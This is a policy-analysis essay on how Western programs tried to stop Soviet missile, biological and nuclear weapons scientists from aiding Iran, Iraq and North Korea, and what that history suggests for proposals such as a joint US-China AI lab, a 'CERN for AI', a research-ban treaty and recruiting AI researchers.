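If Danilenko did help with weapons, a payment program would have had trouble finding him. The STCU was in his city, but the programs found scientists mainly through their institutes, and he had left his several years earlier. He had already done what redirection was supposed to achieve by building a civilian business on a weapons skill, and he approached the embassy when that business struggled. A grant to the company might have kept him in Kyiv, but someone would first have had to recognize the diamond manufacturer as a proliferation risk.

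### Spies and engines in Ukraine

North Korea kept looking for Soviet missile expertise long after the 1990s. In July 2011 Ukrainian agents arrested two North Koreans in a garage in Dnipro, the center of Ukraine's rocket industry, as they photographed what they took to be a secret dissertation. One of them, Ri Tae Gil, worked at a trade mission in neighboring Belarus. A court sentenced both men to eight years for espionage. According to the court papers that CNN (2017) describes, Ri said his job was only to arrange missile training for North Korean experts, and he had tried to get a specialist to teach in North Korea.

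The intended source was an employee of the Yuzhnoye design bureau. According to the Ukrainian authorities, whose version appears in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *N. Korean spies, Ukranian jail make for murky tale*, a reprint from The New York Times, Ri appealed to the employee as a fellow communist, then offered him about $1,000, and the employee went to the security service, which supplied a dissertation stripped of its secrets. We don't know whether the employee had ever received a Western grant, or what he would have done for a larger sum. A Ukrainian officer assured CNN that his service had intercepted every North Korean attempt, but he could only know about the attempts it had discovered.

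In 2017, North Korea tested missiles that could reach the United States. Michael Elleman, a missile analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, argued that their engine derived from the RD-250, a Soviet model once built at the Yuzhmash factory in Dnipro. He suggested that badly paid workers or guards might have stolen engines for smugglers. The Citizen's *N.Korean missiles based on motor from ex-Soviet plant* reports that he did not accuse the Ukrainian government and that Yuzhmash denied any connection with North Korea.

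Ukraine's own inquiry found that Yuzhmash had stopped making the engine in 1991 and dismantled the production line in 1994, according to Turchynov's *Report of Secretary of the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine*. Turchynov said the North Korean engine was a different one, though its builders might have used some RD-250 components, and accused Russian intelligence of planting the story. Ukraine later went further, telling the UN Panel of Experts that the use of such components was "highly likely" (*Note by the President of the Security Council*, 2018). A Russian company originally designed the RD-250, so the design could have leaked from either country. A Russian senator claimed that Ukrainian specialists had been helping North Korea for years. The panel asked Russia for their names and, according to a draft that Shuster saw, received no answer.

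CSIS's *Analyst Links North Korean Missile Engines with Ukrainian Plant* notes that several missile experts doubted Elleman's theory. In *How North Korea makes its missiles*, Pollack accused Elleman and The New York Times of crucial mistakes about how the missiles were developed. American intelligence agencies judged that North Korea could build the engines itself. That contradicts the idea that it depended on smuggled engines, but it does not show who taught its engineers. Experts at the two Ukrainian firms told the UN panel that nobody could develop such an engine from an existing one within two years without outside design and technical support, though these experts had an interest in shifting suspicion to Russia.

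The Ukrainian inquiry counted engines but did not examine whether engineers had left. Yuzhmash's production chief told Shuster that its workforce had shrunk sixfold between 2014 and 2017, and that those lost ranged from welders to top designers. A union organizer said that some had found work in North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. Another rocket scientist agreed to discuss his work in Pyongyang, then backed out. According to Shuster, nobody has ever caught a Ukrainian rocket scientist working there. The STCU still existed and could have paid some of the designers, but its director said that the donors had by then decided the threat was contained. The guards in Elleman's scenario would not have qualified for STCU payments. Parachini and colleagues had warned in 2005 that technicians, retirees and administrative staff could also supply sensitive information.

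### What institutes and governments sold

Iraq obtained gyroscopes, which help guide missiles, from a Russian institute. CNS's *800 Russian Gyroscopes to Iraq* identifies the seller as a testing institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, which disposed of more than 100 submarine-launched missiles between 1990 and 1995 under an arms control treaty. The institute was supposed to find economical uses for the missiles' remains, so disarmament gave it a stock of parts and a reason to sell them. The sale did not require any scientist to leave Russia, and it is not evidence that any Russian went to Baghdad. Paying the institute's researchers to do civilian work would not have stopped its managers from selling the parts.

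Russia's own government was one of Iran's suppliers. It was building a nuclear power plant at Bushehr, and some of the institutes that received IPP money also provided technology and expertise for the plant. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* describes a February 2008 hearing at which members of Congress asked whether the United States was indirectly subsidizing Iran's nuclear program. Samuel Bodman, the secretary of energy, said it was not, because the program paid only for finished work. But he could not tell John Dingell, the committee chairman, whether the money went toward the institutes' overheads or to particular contracts. Another member, Ed Markey, asked whether the program broke a 2005 law against direct or indirect nuclear assistance to states that sponsor terrorism. Bodman didn't know and promised to find out.

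The exchange produced no evidence that American money had reached Bushehr, and working on a civilian power plant is not the same as helping with a bomb. But a grant that pays some of an institute's staff frees the institute's own money for other work. Bodman's answer did not address this problem, and paying scientists through personal bank accounts would not solve it. Moscow had blocked the engineers bound for North Korea, but it approved of Bushehr, and a payment program that relies on the home government's cooperation cannot stop transfers that the government wants.

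### Routes that a grant leaves open

Some contacts require little or no travel. Iran Times, a newspaper for Iranians abroad, mentions earlier news stories about Iranians emailing Russian nuclear scientists and biologists to invite them to lecture in Tehran. This account is secondhand and names nobody, but such approaches would have been easy to make and hard to trace. Iran may also have sought training. A member state told the IAEA that in 1997 Iranian representatives had met officials of an institute in a nuclear-armed state and asked for courses relevant to weapons work. Iran replied that nothing supported the claim, and the agency named neither the institute nor its country.

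| Route | Known or alleged case | What a grant to an individual could do |
|---|---|---|
| Emigration or a long stay | Makeyev engineers, Danilenko | Compete with the offer, if it arrived in time |
| Short visit | Invitations to lecture in Tehran | Little, since most grants were part-time |
| Remote consulting | None confirmed | Little, since a scientist could keep both the grant and the client |
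| Theft or sale of documents | The attempt in Dnipro | Reduce the temptation for people on the payroll |
| Training foreigners | The alleged request of 1997, Iranians at Russian reactor sites | Nothing, if an institute or ministry arranges it |
| Sale by an institute or with official approval | Gyroscopes for Iraq, Bushehr | Nothing directly |

### Why are there so few known cases?

One explanation is that the grants kept scientists at home. If so, the people who left should mostly be those without grants. Both cases fit this explanation, because the Makeyev engineers tried to leave before the programs began and Danilenko was outside the institutes the programs targeted.

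However, most senior weapons scientists never received an American grant through the two centers, and hardly any of them are known to have gone to Iran, Iraq or North Korea either. Some received European or Japanese money, but probably not enough to explain why so few are known to have gone. Either something besides grants kept people from going, or many departures went unnoticed.

Detection was poor. Police caught the Makeyev engineers when dozens of them turned up at an international airport, but ten had flown to North Korea two months earlier. The IAEA's public account of Danilenko's work appeared about fifteen years after he arrived in Iran. Ukraine learned of the 2011 plot because the man North Korea was trying to bribe reported it. A physicist who answered questions by email or spent a holiday lecturing in Tehran would probably have escaped notice, so the known cases are a minimum.

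There is also evidence of obstacles unrelated to Western money, such as the Russian police and a Ukrainian engineer who refused to sell secrets. The buyers also had other suppliers. Iran got help with uranium enrichment from a clandestine supply network, and North Korea is thought to have acquired its enrichment technology from Pakistan. The buyers may have wanted fewer Soviet scientists than Western governments feared.

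The small number of cases is therefore weak evidence that the payments succeeded. It also doesn't show that little harm was done, because a few experienced people can save a weapons program a lot of time. Viktor Moisa, a retired rocket scientist, told Shuster in Dnipro that North Korea would need many years to master the RD-250's technology on its own. With a team of Soviet-trained engineers, he said, "We could do it in a year and a half."

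## What happened to Soviet biological weapons scientists, whose skills had civilian buyers?

Few civilian employers needed submarine missile designers, but drug and vaccine makers worldwide hired microbiologists. The Soviet Union used this overlap between civilian and military work to hide its biological weapons program. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning such weapons, and the next year it created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but took its main tasks from the military. The founding date comes from *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (Shalkovskyi 2002), a master's thesis by a Ukrainian diplomat. Biopreparat had more than half of the weapons program's staff, according to *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek 1998), a statement to the US Congress by Kenneth Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director until he defected to the United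 States in 1992.

*Bioweapons from Russia* (Tucker, 1999) puts Biopreparat's staff at about 40,000, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers. It also developed real medicines and vaccines, and some of its employees did not know that their work also served a weapons program. In *Toxic Archipelago* (Smithson, 1999), which draws partly on interviews in Moscow, one institute director recalls working for about two years before realizing that his research was part of a weapons project.

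Biological weapons scientists were the Soviet weapons specialists who had the most in common with AI researchers, because their skills also had civilian buyers. Much of what an AI researcher knows is useful to both an ordinary software company and an army, and the work can look the same in either place.

After Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons program had existed, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities. Western teams went to ten Russian sites, and Russian teams went to eight American ones. US officials told Smithson that when the Russians visited American commercial plants in 1994, they treated idle production capacity as a sign that the plants could make weapons. The visits to Russia stopped that year, and Russia never opened its four main military institutes.

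### Grants that came late

In 1992 Gates told Congress he was particularly worried about biological weapons scientists because their skills had no civilian counterpart. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment took nearly the opposite view. Smithson writes that funders at first gave priority to nuclear scientists because almost every country had people with degrees in medicine and microbiology, so biological expertise seemed too common to be worth guarding. The funders also worried about paying for research with military uses. Biologists had only 4 percent of the ISTC's projects by 1996, according to Tucker, and about 15 percent in 1998.

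By then their institutes were short of money. The operating budget of the microbiology center at Obolensk, near Moscow, fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) reports that many senior scientists at the six institutes its auditors visited earned $40 to $80 a month. Vector, a virology center in Siberia, lost half of its 4,000 employees between 1990 and 1999. Directors dismissed junior and support staff to keep senior scientists. Smithson heard that engineers who left the institutes found jobs at biotechnology companies around Moscow, but that scientists ended up in banks or the computer industry. Russia had some civilian demand for biologists in the 1990s, but not much.

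From 1994 to 1999 the United States set aside about $20 million for former biological weapons scientists. The International Science and Technology Center's share was $8.5 million for 61 projects, which employed about 1,655 people, including 745 senior weapons scientists. That is roughly $5,100 a person over the whole period, including equipment. The Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention program spent $11.7 million on 53 projects involving 570 people, though much of its money stayed in the United States.

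The US government then planned to spend about $220 million between 2000 and 2004. Roughly half was for civilian research, and the Departments of Agriculture and Health and Human Services joined as sponsors. Another $36 million was for joint research on dangerous diseases, which the Department of Defense hoped would improve American defenses. Some members of Congress objected that this would keep Russia's weapons teams together. State Department official Anne Harrington answered that Russia would study these diseases anyway, so the United States should steer the work in a peaceful direction.

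For the most sensitive projects, the Department of Defense wanted American scientists to work in the Russian laboratories as monitors. It expected each monitor to cost about $250,000 a year, roughly as much as a year of ISTC grants for 30 to 50 scientists, and thought monitors might eventually take up half of its budget for joint research. As of April 2000, Russia had not agreed to let them live and work at the institutes.

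### Test kits and medicines

None of IPP's biotechnology projects had produced a commercial product by 1999. The institutes did better with companies they set up themselves, although most of the sums were tiny. Smithson found that an institute in St. Petersburg had earned $5,000 in profit from a digestive medicine and $2,000 in a year from a protein for cancer patients, developed with an ISTC grant. Its best product, another medical protein, had sales of $80,000 in 1998. A company on the grounds of Obolensk had captured over 40 percent of the Russian market for the laboratory supplies it sold. The country's main chemical weapons institute, whose staff faced a similar problem, earned about half its operating budget by selling ten medicines.

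Vector had several companies. One made an enriched milk product for children, and another mostly repackaged imported drugs, which made little use of weapons expertise. The most durable, Vector-Best, makes diagnostic test kits. Vector-Best's *History of the company* traces it to a workshop that opened inside Vector in 1989, five years before the ISTC made its first grant. The company's first product was an HIV test for the Soviet state, according to an export profile by Made in Russia (2025), and in 1992 it had 70 employees and four products. It now makes more than 600. EMIS's *Vector-Best AO* (2025), a business-data profile, lists 1,034 employees in 2023 and sales growth of 13.1 percent in 2024.

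Vector-Best is good evidence that customers can eventually support people who would otherwise need subsidies. It is weaker evidence that conversion keeps weapons scientists employed, because these profiles do not show how many staff had worked on weapons. The ISTC had little hope of turning its oldest grantees into entrepreneurs. Its unwritten goal, Smithson reports, was to keep them at their institutes until they retired, and it reserved its business training for mid-career scientists.

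### Offers from Tehran

Iran was the most active recruiter. In December 1998 The New York Times reported that Iranians had offered former biological weapons scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova as much as $5,000 a month, and that at least five Russians had accepted. Tucker, who summarizes the article, adds that Iranian delegations usually asked about scientific exchanges or business. Only two of the scientists interviewed said the Iranians had explicitly invited them to help with biological weapons. Valeriy Lipkin, deputy director of a Moscow institute, said his institute had turned down a delegation that approached him in 1997.

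A Russian institute director and more than one American official told Smithson that the article was accurate. Russian biologists also told her that colleagues had gone to Iran to teach or do AIDS research, and they were convinced that these colleagues did not know the Iranians wanted them for weapons work. Loyalty to friends may have influenced this view, but it is plausible, since someone joining a civilian laboratory in Tehran could have been as poorly informed as Biopreparat's recruits had been.

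Most of the scientists Iran approached appear to have refused. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iran Biological Overview*, Iran approached dozens of them, and most of its efforts failed. Officials at three of the six institutes that GAO visited said that countries of concern had proposed questionable research to them. They said they had declined because they had promised the United States, as a condition of receiving aid, not to work with such countries. After learning of approaches from Iran and others, American officials visited about ten institutes and warned them that any such work would end all their American and ISTC funding.

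This is better evidence that the payments worked than anything from the nuclear institutes, because the buyer, the offer and the reason for refusing are known. But it comes from people who depended on the money and were talking to auditors from the country that paid it. State and Defense Department officials also told GAO that the programs had discouraged cooperation with Iran and similar countries at 15 or more institutes, but their evidence was classified.

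An ISTC grant paid a scientist $400 to $700 a month, and Iran was offering at least seven times as much. Tucker thinks few Russians wanted to leave their family and friends for a foreign culture, even for more money, so a grant only had to make staying bearable. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) adds that Americans in the programs came to believe that personal ties with the scientists might do much to prevent the spread of weapons.

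### How many left?

The best-known emigrants went to the West. One senior scientist defected in 1989, and Alibek was working for an American research organization by 1998. About 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated by the mid-1990s, according to Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser whom Tucker cites. Smithson gives the same number. Shalkovskyi attributes a figure of 3,000 to Weber, but this appears to have an extra zero. Nobody knew how many of them had gone to countries that wanted biological weapons.

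Shalkovskyi estimates that at least a few hundred of Russia's chemical and biological weapons scientists emigrated, but this is a guess based on emigration from Russian science as a whole. The thesis concludes that the loss was very limited, although Iran and Syria hired some Russian experts. It also cites an estimate that for every Russian scientist who emigrated, ten left science for other work at home.

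Not everyone who wanted to sell their skills found a buyer. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. He later approached the president of Kalmykia, a region of Russia, but neither replied.

Smithson found no sign that chemical weapons scientists had gone to work for hostile governments. But she describes a deal in which the general who ran Yeltsin's committee on chemical and biological disarmament agreed to sell equipment and chemical ingredients to a Syrian laboratory. Yeltsin fired him in 1994, after the deal came to light. As with Iraq's gyroscopes, paying researchers to stay at home would not have prevented the sale.

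### What one recruit could take along

Most of these scientists knew only part of how to make a biological weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Building a Forward Line of Defense* gives estimates of 5,000 to 10,000 people with relevant skills, but Alibek thought only about 100 of them could make a weapon from beginning to end.

Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, studied a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan and argued that developing a weapon an army could use required tacit knowledge, which the plant's staff had built up over years, as well as money, recipes and equipment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, reached a similar conclusion from the American and Soviet programs, where even assembling the right information and experts did not guarantee success. Her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, explains that biology is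 especially demanding because living organisms respond unpredictably to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so a program depends heavily on people with specialized experience. The book draws on interviews with veterans of both programs, which reviewers in a scholarly roundtable published by ISSF particularly praised.

She attributes much of the difficulty to how scientists share their methods and learn from one another. A scientist who moves abroad alone leaves behind the colleagues who knew the other steps. On this view, five Russians in Tehran were less dangerous than their number and training suggest, and anyone paying scientists to stay should worry more about a whole team leaving together, as the Makeyev engineers tried to do.

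The CIA was more worried, warning in a report cited by GAO that countries and terrorist groups could make "dramatic leaps forward" by importing Russian talent. The two views are compatible if the buyer already has a working team, since a newcomer might know the one thing the team lacks. A group with no laboratory or staff would gain much less from the same person.

If the knowledge belongs to teams, however, a team gradually loses it as members leave for banks and software companies, and a grant that keeps them together also preserves it. State and Defense Department officials agreed with GAO that American support might help Russian scientists keep their skills and their institutes keep the capacity to develop weapons. Alibek believed Biopreparat's leaders tolerated foreign money for this reason. The leaders could no longer fund the institutes themselves, but they still had enough influence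 to fire the director of one that had received a lot of American aid.

New methods may have made tacit knowledge less of a barrier to making biological weapons. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, describes a standard view, which he had often presented in lectures, that scientific advances have simplified experiments that once took great skill. That view led an American commission to predict in 2008 that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction by 2013, most likely a biological one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed, but this is only modest evidence that the work remained hard, because an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out.

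Tucker also worried that scientists might advise foreign programs by email or sell detailed Soviet "cookbooks," written instructions that he thought would greatly help a country building its own arsenal. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect a buyer to struggle with such documents without the people who had used them. She discussed newer technology in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. According to a summary of her position by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, new tools and AI do not remove this barrier because they create problems that take new expertise to solve.

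Her reply is most convincing for tools that still need a trained operator. It is less convincing for software that can answer a beginner's questions during the work, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. The programs she studied ended long before such software existed, so we can't learn from them how much of a colleague's help the software now replaces.

### Customers and conditions

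Private customers gave the institutes an income that did not depend on foreign governments. At one institute in Serpukhov, south of Moscow, contract work brought in enough by 1999 that ISTC grants paid only about 30 percent of staff salaries.

The same trade gave weapons buyers a respectable reason to approach the institutes, since an Iranian delegation asking about business looked like any other customer. In 1997 UN inspectors found a document describing Iraq's negotiations with an official Russian delegation over a large fermentation vessel, which Iraq said was for making animal feed. Before 1991, Iraq had used a similar feed plant to produce biological weapons. Tucker says it is not known whether Russia delivered the vessel. Smithson warned that as institutes formed companies that traded abroad, people, materials and equipment would become harder to track.

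The grants gave American officials some access to more than 30 of about 50 nonmilitary institutes. In January 2000 the Department of Defense told Congress it had "high confidence" that institutes such as Vector and Obolensk were not doing offensive work. This confidence did not extend to the closed military institutes, and officials admitted to GAO that none of their safeguards would stop a scientist from later using the same skills there.

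The access and the promises both depended on the institutes needing the money. Directors called the ISTC grants crucial to their budgets, so a threat to withdraw them was serious. Once an institute could support itself through sales, the threat would matter much less, and the funder would have to offer something else in return for a promise not to work with Iran. American officials nevertheless wanted the institutes to become self-supporting and were considering plans for them to "graduate" from aid. IPP intended to stop funding new projects by 2005.

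## What has been proposed for including a rival's AI researchers?

Chinese AI companies can pay their own staff, unlike the Russian biology institutes of the 1990s. People who want to include Chinese researchers have therefore proposed other incentives, such as a place at the world's best laboratory, access to compute or a job abroad. Most of these proposals aim to slow a dangerous race or share the benefits of AI. Few aim to keep know-how from spreading, and one would deliberately spread it.

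### One laboratory for both rivals

The boldest plan would merge a leading American AI developer with a leading Chinese one. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek as the partners and "OpenSeek" as the name. The lab would attract the best researchers from both countries by offering the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the most compute. Both governments would put their AI spending into it. Its staff would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the compute for running them roughly equally.

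Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, argue that if the first country to build very powerful AI could dominate the other militarily, the one falling behind in the race would have a reason to attack before that happened. A state that builds fewer nuclear missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, which gives it another reason to disarm. But a state that gave up frontier AI would lose new medicines and economic growth as well as weapons, so they expect neither country to do this.

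However, an AI model is software, so the leader could help its rival catch up at almost no cost by giving it a copy. The obstacle is trust, since either country could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world. As long as the laboratory stays ahead, each country knows it has the best model available.

This would prevent a gap between the rivals, but it would not keep knowledge from spreading. American methods would reach Chinese researchers as soon as they started work, and Goldstein and Salib call such leaks "a feature". The Chinese staff could then pass the methods on to other Chinese companies or to the army, and the plan does nothing to discourage this. The effect on third parties is harder to predict. High pay might stop people from leaving for another government, but more people would know the newest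 methods, and the plan doesn't limit where they could work afterwards.

The Chinese government would have to agree to all of this and pay for part of it. The American government would have to share its most advanced models and a good deal of its compute, in effect offering China technology as an inducement. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller similarly lists technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could persuade a state not to attack a rival's AI projects. Such a reward goes to the rival state, whereas the post-Soviet programs mainly paid the experts themselves.

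### Projects modeled on CERN

Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), the physicist John Ellis explains that CERN's projects depend mainly on about 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries. CERN's founding convention forbids work for military purposes and requires the organization to publish its results or make them generally available.

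Access to CERN can survive a collapse in political relations. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026), which treats such ties as a danger, reports that a total of 244 researchers at an institute in Dubna, near Moscow, and members of their families still have on-site access four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Another 80 of the institute's researchers can still use CERN's computing systems. This access comes mostly through large international projects.

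An AI laboratory that followed CERN's publication rule would spread know-how to everyone, including third parties. Some supporters of a "CERN for AI" want something close to this. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes one with its own data centers that would bring in researchers from countries short of compute. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the same name for his proposal to merge the leading AI efforts into a single, highly secure project, which would instead limit the spread of know-how.

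CERN's ban on military work would also be hard to copy. In the same collection as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are intertwined and often functionally identical. A joint project could refuse to build weapons and still produce a model that an army could use.

Member governments would normally pay for such a project. CFG, a European think tank, proposes in *Building CERN for AI* that funding come from the European Union, its member countries and private partners, plus income from licenses and renting out compute. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, it warns that a public project could easily lose the competition for talent. It suggests hiring a few famous scientists to attract others, as the British and American AI safety institutes did.

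A joint project does little to contain knowledge if its members or their rivals can continue the same work elsewhere, so some supporters combine it with a pause. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other major AI company agreed to one. He said he thought so, and that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they neared human-level AI, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead for an international inspection agency. Its author would back joint development only as part of a credible package that included a pause.

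### Paying researchers to stop

The most detailed plan for restricting outside work is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that thinks superhuman AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs and research toward superhuman AI. Member states could not fund, teach, host or publish the prohibited research. A globally monitored development project might follow, perhaps decades later.

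The coalition would interview researchers, track where they worked and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the group critical to frontier AI is small, probably in the hundreds. The contributor lists for six leading models add up to 2,708 names, and they estimated that the top companies employed about 5,000 researchers in all. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget. These estimates cover the people building the best models in 2025. Some of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences could presumably learn to do the same work.

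The draft is unusual among AI proposals in citing the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. Scher and colleagues point out that a research ban could leave experts unemployed, and they cite the center as an example of how incentives can complement penalties. Paying Soviet scientists seemed sensible partly because they were idle and had dangerous skills, and a ban would put AI researchers in a similar position. Scher and colleagues also cite the center as a precedent for monitoring where researchers work, but it is a weaker precedent for this because it could not track scientists on the days it was not paying them.

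If inspectors could enforce the ban, it would limit all three kinds of spread, because nobody could lawfully use or teach the forbidden methods. It would also require more from Beijing than any other plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government has the political will for it.

### Hiring experts away

Recruitment does not need the rival government's agreement. The recruiting country offers a visa, an employer offers a paid job, and the expert moves. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Paperclip, the secret American program that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as precedent for controlling researchers "by simply paying them well". But Germany had just lost the war and could neither employ the engineers nor object to their recruitment. China can employ its AI researchers, object to their recruitment, and use exit controls to stop them from leaving the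 country.

Each departure takes a skilled person away from the rival's programs, though colleagues who stay keep the knowledge they shared. A recruit who settles in the United States is also less likely to work for a third party. But some recruits may learn American methods and go home. The United States already tries to limit this through export law, which can require an employer to get a license before sharing controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the country. Applying that rule strictly would protect secrets but make the job less attractive to the best researchers.

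Other countries may compete for the same people. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint project without the United States or China, whose members could "call home" leading researchers. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside those two. That figure overstates how many researchers such a project could expect to attract, because it includes people who left their home countries long ago and may not want to return.

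| Proposal | Spread to third parties | Spread inside the rival's programs | Spread back to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged US-China laboratory | Uncertain | Not reduced | Intended |
| Open project like CERN | Increased by publication | Increased | Increased |
| Treaty banning outside research | Reduced if enforced | Reduced if enforced | Reduced if enforced |
| Recruitment | Reduced for those who move | Reduced somewhat | Increased if recruits go home |

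### When nuclear laboratories tried it

The United States has tried scientific cooperation with Chinese experts who had secure jobs in a rising state. Its nuclear weapons laboratories and China's first made contact in the late 1970s and set up a formal program in the 1990s. Hecker (2026) describes this cooperation in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. He directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped design the program, so he has a reason to defend it, but he also includes details that support its critics' case.

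Much of the early contact went through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had quiet ties to China's weapons program. In the early 1980s he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples for his old colleagues to analyze. The Chinese asked for help with electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, but American officials refused. Chinese physicists also made long visits to the civilian accelerator at Los Alamos, and from 1984 American laboratories trained Chinese specialists to keep track of nuclear material.

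In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Their hosts suggested cooperation in computational physics, lasers, shock waves and several other fields. The US State Department limited the program to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

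But the Chinese weapons scientists most wanted to cooperate on basic science. Hu Side, who had run the academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related tasks. He wanted scientific cooperation because it would improve China's research more cheaply than working alone. The United States was much less willing to share that knowledge than to provide the salary money the Russian institutes had needed.

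Hecker credits the cooperation with greatly improving the security of nuclear material in China. Five Chinese scientists who completed long training visits by 1994 became the foundation of the country's system for tracking this material. After 2000, when cooperation continued mainly with civilian institutes, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material near 2008 Olympic venues and agreed to build a training center. Hecker also thinks cooperation encouraged China to accept international rules against spreading nuclear weapons. China had earlier helped Iran and Pakistan, so a change in its policy could matter more than preventing individual scientists from selling their skills. The effect of the laboratories' work is difficult to separate from that of China's growing involvement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

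Hecker's visits also gave the Americans a better view of the Chinese weapons complex than they had ever had. Three of the five people on an earlier American visit to Lop Nur, in 1990, had links to intelligence analysis, and he says the Chinese knew it.

### How a spy scandal ended the exchanges

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA documents showing that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox, which was already investigating satellite exports, took up the matter in 1998. Its classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs. In March The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there.

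Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage. The information had probably helped China focus its later work, and the panel thought China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also noted that scientific contacts might have benefits and recommended assessing those separately. The informant's documents surfaced a year before the first joint workshop, so the joint projects cannot have been the source of the leak. Earlier visits could have been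 the source, but Hecker reports no evidence that they were.

The exchanges ended anyway. American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off the American laboratories for several years. In 2004 Hu supported a new start, but the general in charge of China's nuclear weapons research first wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency got agreement in Washington on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The program for the weapons laboratories never resumed. China's weapons scientists had also worked with Russian counterparts since the early 1990s, and that cooperation continued.

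### Would Beijing take the knowledge and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to break any agreement to limit AI. They argue that courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. China is behind in the best models and in the chips needed to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They also doubt that inspectors could check compliance, because the same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email.

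They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, as a warning, because some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programs. (They say an AI model wrote most of the part of their article that contains this argument.) They want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent instead.

Hecker's account partly supports Dodge and Hochberg. He believes China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted particular secrets. Over about two decades, the Chinese academy recruited scientists who had trained in the West. These scientists brought back habits such as testing computer codes against experiments, which Hecker thinks were worth more than any specific information. If he is right, a joint AI laboratory could leak valuable know-how even if every file stayed secure. But Hecker reaches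 a different conclusion. He thinks China would have built a modern weapons complex anyway, and that the United States lost one of its few ways to observe it by ending the exchanges.

Goldstein and Salib partly answer the objection that China would cheat. They argue that China could not steal the joint laboratory's knowledge, because the agreement would already entitle it to everything. A secret Chinese project would also matter little if the joint laboratory had better people and more compute. But such a project could improve on each new model from the joint laboratory, and even a small lead might be valuable. The plan includes no inspections to find a secret project, and the United States could run one too.

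Scher and colleagues rely on inspections and intelligence agencies to find secret work. They expect a determined agency to notice a large effort involving many researchers and chips. They concede that a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American AI executives pressed for a deal with China in September 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the deal could fit on one page, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). American officials had hoped for a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. After delays, AI became one subject in a trade meeting.

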